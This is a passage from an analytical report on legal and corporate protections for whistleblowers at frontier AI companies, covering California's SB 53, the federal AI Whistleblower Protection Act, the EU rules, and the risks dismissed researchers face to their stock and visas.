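Some people who seem silent may have reported a danger confidentially. If a researcher goes to California's Attorney General under SB 53, or persuades her manager to delay a release, the public may never learn of it. The published cases could therefore undercount both the people who keep quiet and those who speak up.

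The July letter on slowing AI development comes closest to a count that includes staff who didn't speak out. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed it, and Wang guessed that its 1,386 signatories made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than speaking alone, since a company can't easily dismiss them all. Even so, by Wang's guess, about nine in ten employees didn't sign. Some disagreed with the letter, while others may never have seen it or may have been afraid to sign, and the signatures don't show how many belong to each group.

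## Legal protections, company policies and surveys

Some of the employees who kept quiet may have underestimated or overestimated their legal protection. American law mainly protects whistleblowers from dismissal and offers less protection against secrecy agreements and forced arbitration. Neither existing laws nor pending bills settle what happens to a dismissed employee's unvested stock or visa.

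### State laws

Under California Labor Code section 1102.5, employers can't punish any employee, whether or not they work on safety, for reporting a violation of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. They also can't adopt policies that stop staff from reporting. LawAI considers this the most important existing protection for people at frontier developers, but it covers only violations of law. If a company legally releases a model that its own tests found dangerous, section 1102.5 doesn't protect a researcher who tells the government about the tests.

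SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects reports of catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken, as well as reports that the company has violated SB 53 itself. The threshold for a catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In the draft that LawAI analysed, the danger also had to come from one of four sources: weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack, loss of control over a model, or a model acting almost alone in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. LawAI said a test showing that a model could help terrorists use conventional explosives probably wouldn't qualify.

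Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened some safeguards. The draft covered contractors as well as employees, but the final law protects only employees whose job includes dealing with critical safety risks. Another change broadened the law by lowering the draft's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries.

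An engineer with no safety role can still benefit somewhat from SB 53. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that breaks its own framework may be violating state law. If she reports the violation, section 1102.5 should protect her. She lacks protection mainly when she reports a danger that breaks no law, though a colleague on the safety team who makes the same report may be covered.

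Another California law, SB 497, makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report, courts presume it was retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the federal bill. This would matter in a dispute like the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, which came within weeks of her objections, but only if those objections counted as protected reports.

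Most other states protect only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, though Illinois seems to be another. LawAI notes that Illinois's general whistleblower law covers any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. That standard is much easier to meet than the one in California's SB 53, so the Illinois law could protect a researcher who reports a danger that would not qualify for protection in California.

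### Europe

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Transformer reports that the EU's AI Act added specific protections for people working with AI companies, and that in November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool they can use to report breaches. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a dangerous release is more likely to break EU law than American federal law.

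The directive also protects more people and more kinds of disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, draws on the directive in its standards for whistleblowing policies. These include protecting former staff, contractors and suppliers, responding to reports within three months, and protecting people who go to the press if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

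The directive doesn't bind Britain, where Google DeepMind has its main office. British employees can take claims to an employment tribunal, and the Future of Life Institute describes two recent ones against Google. A DeepMind engineer alleged that the company had unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. A judge dismissed the other claim, from a sales employee who said she faced retaliation for reporting a manager's behaviour. Neither case concerned model safety, so they are a poor guide to how a tribunal would treat a safety researcher.

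### The federal bills

The US Congress has protected whistleblowers through separate laws for individual industries, including railways and food. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a Senate bill, would protect whistleblowers in AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it went to the committee responsible for labour. It was still pending in November 2026.

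The US Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or someone with authority inside the company. It covers reports of violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. LawAI views the bill favourably, chiefly because a whistleblower wouldn't have to identify a law that was broken.

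| Cost of speaking out | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | Give a successful claimant the job back, double back pay and damages |
| Lost stock | Nothing specific |
| Secrecy agreement | Stop the employer from enforcing it against a protected report |
| Forced arbitration | Let the employee take a claim to the Labor Department and then to court, whatever the contract requires |
| Loss of a visa | Nothing specific |

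Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about responding appropriately. Under that wording, a researcher would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. The company could then cite almost any response, such as a meeting or a new test, in its defence. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does.

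The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025), a sponsor, cited restrictive severance and secrecy agreements as a central reason for the bill. But the bill would help only after someone had made a report, so companies could still put frightening clauses in their contracts. Sayidali and colleagues cite a government report from March 2026 that found such clauses discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. By contrast, under securities rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company just for using an agreement that impedes reports to the commission. One such case in the 2024 fiscal year ended in an $18 million penalty. Whistleblowers relied on the same rule in their 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts.

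The bill would also leave out many people who test models for these companies. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower, so it may not protect a METR evaluator or an unpaid academic against an AI company that cuts off their access. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to an unreleased model under a written agreement.

In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extended coverage to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

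Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broader draft that month, the Great American AI Act, but had not yet formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft offers remedies similar to those in Grassley's bill and covers contractors, but it protects only reports of violations of federal AI law. The draft would greatly expand that law, however, by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to audits.

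The draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as templates that the draft would turn into national standards. If the final text replaced SB 53's whistleblower rules with the draft's narrower ones, Californian researchers could lose their protection for reporting a danger when no law has been broken. Section 1102.5 should remain in force, because the draft leaves general laws in place.

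### Stock and visas after a dismissal

Back pay alone would do little for a dismissed safety researcher whose main loss is her stock. Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would probably let courts compensate her for it, but they call the case law on unvested stock thin and contested. Some courts have treated stock as recoverable damages, while others have found its value too speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

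Suppose a researcher earns a salary of $280,000 and has $2 million of stock that vests evenly over four years. Her company dismisses her for making a protected report. She finds another job after three months at the same salary but with no stock, and wins her case two years after the dismissal. Courts usually subtract what a worker has earned elsewhere, so her back pay is $70,000, which the bill would double to $140,000. If the court also counts the $1 million of stock that would have vested by then, the doubled award is $2.14 million.

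Before reporting, she estimates a 30% chance of being dismissed and, if she is, a 50% chance of winning her case. The table leaves out legal costs and covers only the case where she doesn't go back to her old job.

| How the court treats stock | Award if she wins | Average loss after a dismissal | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leaves it out of back pay | $140,000 | $2.0 million | $600,000 |
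| Counts what would have vested | $2.14 million | $1.0 million | $300,000 |

If the researcher values speaking out at $500,000, whether she reports depends on how her stock would be treated. She can't know this in advance, and the uncertainty also deters her. Gitau and colleagues suggest adding equity to the bill's definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would also list clawing back stock as a form of retaliation. SB 53 already forbids employers from taking away stock in retaliation, but a California court would still have to decide what unvested shares were worth.

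Reinstatement would save stock that was not yet due to vest, if the researcher was willing to return to a company she had sued. Anthropic's public listing may have given its staff another legal route. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* says the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. A researcher who believed that Anthropic had misled investors about a failed safety test could perhaps rely on the Act. Gitau and colleagues describe its compensation standard as broad and meant to make the whistleblower whole, so the Act may also be better suited to recovering the value of lost stock.

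A dismissed visa holder generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor, and none of the federal proposals would extend that period. Under Grassley's bill, the Labor Department would have 180 days to decide her complaint before she could go to court, so she might have to leave the country before she could win her job back.

Gitau and colleagues propose letting a researcher stay in the country and work for up to two years if she has credible evidence that retaliation has put her immigration status at risk. She wouldn't have to win her case first, and could renew this permission while her complaint was pending. They would also forbid retaliation through any action that affects immigration status. This rule could cover a manager who delays a green card application, though the researcher would still have to show why the manager delayed it.

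### The case against broader protection

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's model weights or training methods by hiring one person with access to them, which would give developers less reason to invest in research. A public disclosure could also create the danger it was meant to prevent, for example by explaining how to get a model to help build a weapon.

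These are good reasons to limit who may receive a report, but weaker reasons to deny protection to someone who reports confidentially to a government office with secure systems. LawAI recommends setting up such an office or a hotline, partly because companies would worry less about trade secrets if employees had a single protected way to report.

Protection for public disclosure is harder to design. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if official channels have failed, the danger is imminent, or the whistleblower reasonably believes that using official channels would be futile. The last condition could cover a large share of disclosures, because many employees already expect official reports to achieve nothing. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information, and they acknowledge that protecting people who go straight to the public would be new in American law.

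Broader protection could also encourage unfounded claims. Most whistleblower laws protect a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong, because otherwise few people would risk reporting. But that protection also lets an employee who expects a bad review make dismissal harder by raising a safety concern first. A 90-day presumption of retaliation gives employees more reason to do this, and two years of permission to stay in the country would add to it for a visa holder facing an ordinary layoff. Evidence from other industries is fairly reassuring, since higher unemployment benefits and larger rewards both brought more reports without an obvious surge in frivolous ones. But safety inspectors and fraud investigators had clearer standards for judging those reports than a regulator would have for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release.

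Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A company that feared such fines might let fewer employees see worrying test results, which would leave it with fewer potential whistleblowers but also fewer people able to fix the problem.

### What companies promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. It replaced the three-page document with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. The new policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. If the case involves retaliation, discrimination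 or harassment, OpenAI also promises to check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

AIWI also found gaps in the policy. It has no appeals process and doesn't commit OpenAI to several things that SB 53 requires, including monthly updates during an investigation, quarterly reports to directors and a yearly notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but employees couldn't tell from the policy. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, since most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss staff at will.

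Anthropic has published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. It keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal. The table shows what the public could read of five companies' whistleblowing policies in mid-2026, and how the Future of Life Institute scored them.

| Company | Public document | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---:|
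| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Whistleblowing policy | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | None | 1.0 |

The small differences among the top three mean little. The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so the scores partly measure how much a company disclosed. At least one zero looks wrong. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although AIWI had listed it as a strength of even the shorter 2024 policy.

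The companies' survey answers are more informative than the totals. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it set no timelines for investigations, but by 2026 it had adopted some. Its 2026 list of people protected from retaliation included contractors, suppliers and research partners but not former employees. OpenAI answered "full" when asked whether it protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators and journalists, but its added note mentioned only government agencies. Elsewhere in the survey, it acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures. The protection it called full therefore doesn't seem to cover someone who gives a test result to a newspaper.

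Anthropic answered that its agreements contained no confidentiality or non-disparagement terms that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its clauses limited only public disclosure, and reported no changes to its policy in 2026. Meta said it was developing a way for staff to report catastrophic dangers, anonymously if they wished. Those reports would ultimately reach its chief AI officer, which could discourage staff from complaining about that officer's decisions.

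Companies wrote all these answers about themselves, and a policy can't show how managers behave. Meta promises no retaliation in its general code of conduct, but it obtained an arbitration order that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The federal bill's limit on arbitration probably wouldn't help her promote the book, because the bill protects reports to officials and managers, not publicity. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers nine months after it expanded its policy. Its reasons are disputed, and an outsider can learn little about them from the policy alone.

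AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It bases this advice partly on research by Kohn and others, who found that more than nine in ten whistleblowers in retaliation cases brought against companies under federal law had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people start inside the company. Suppose 95 of 100 whistleblowers report internally and five report externally. If employers punish nine of the 95 and one of the five, internal reports account for 90% of the retaliation cases, but external reporting is about twice as risky.

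A better reason for AIWI's advice is that someone who follows the company's procedure could end up with less legal protection than someone who goes to the regulator first. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only inside the company and never go to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### What staff know and trust

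AIWI has interviewed current and former employees of frontier developers, and reported in 2025 that many didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One person felt poorly informed about the procedures and found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking human resources how to report a danger suggests that the employee has one to report, so a published policy helps by letting people learn the procedures without asking.

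The interviews help identify obstacles but can't show how common they are. AIWI chose whom to quote, and it campaigns for the changes that the interviews seem to justify. People with bad experiences also have more reason to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. The interviewees described what they expected to happen if they made a report, which few may have done. SB 53 and OpenAI's longer policy came after the interviews, so awareness may have improved since.

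Studying these employees is difficult partly because some companies dislike the attention. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he didn't name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign to get companies to publish details of their reporting systems.

A larger survey by AIWI is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness, barriers to speaking up, how people judge concerns and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI plans to publish a report but had released no results as of June 2026.

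Anonymity makes it hard to confirm that respondents work where they claim to. AIWI plans to recruit through trusted routes, include questions that only insiders could easily answer, and remove contradictory responses. It also says it will check metadata about how people complete the survey for suspicious patterns, although the same page promises "no metadata collection". This inconsistency might deter security-conscious researchers from taking part.

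The results will also depend on who chooses to answer. People with a serious concern may be more eager than their colleagues to take part, or too frightened to do so, and these biases could push the results in opposite directions. AIWI doesn't plan to compare companies, and its published list of topics doesn't mention respondents' unvested stock or visa status. Without those details, the survey could show that many employees fear retaliation, but not whether people with more to lose are less willing to speak out.
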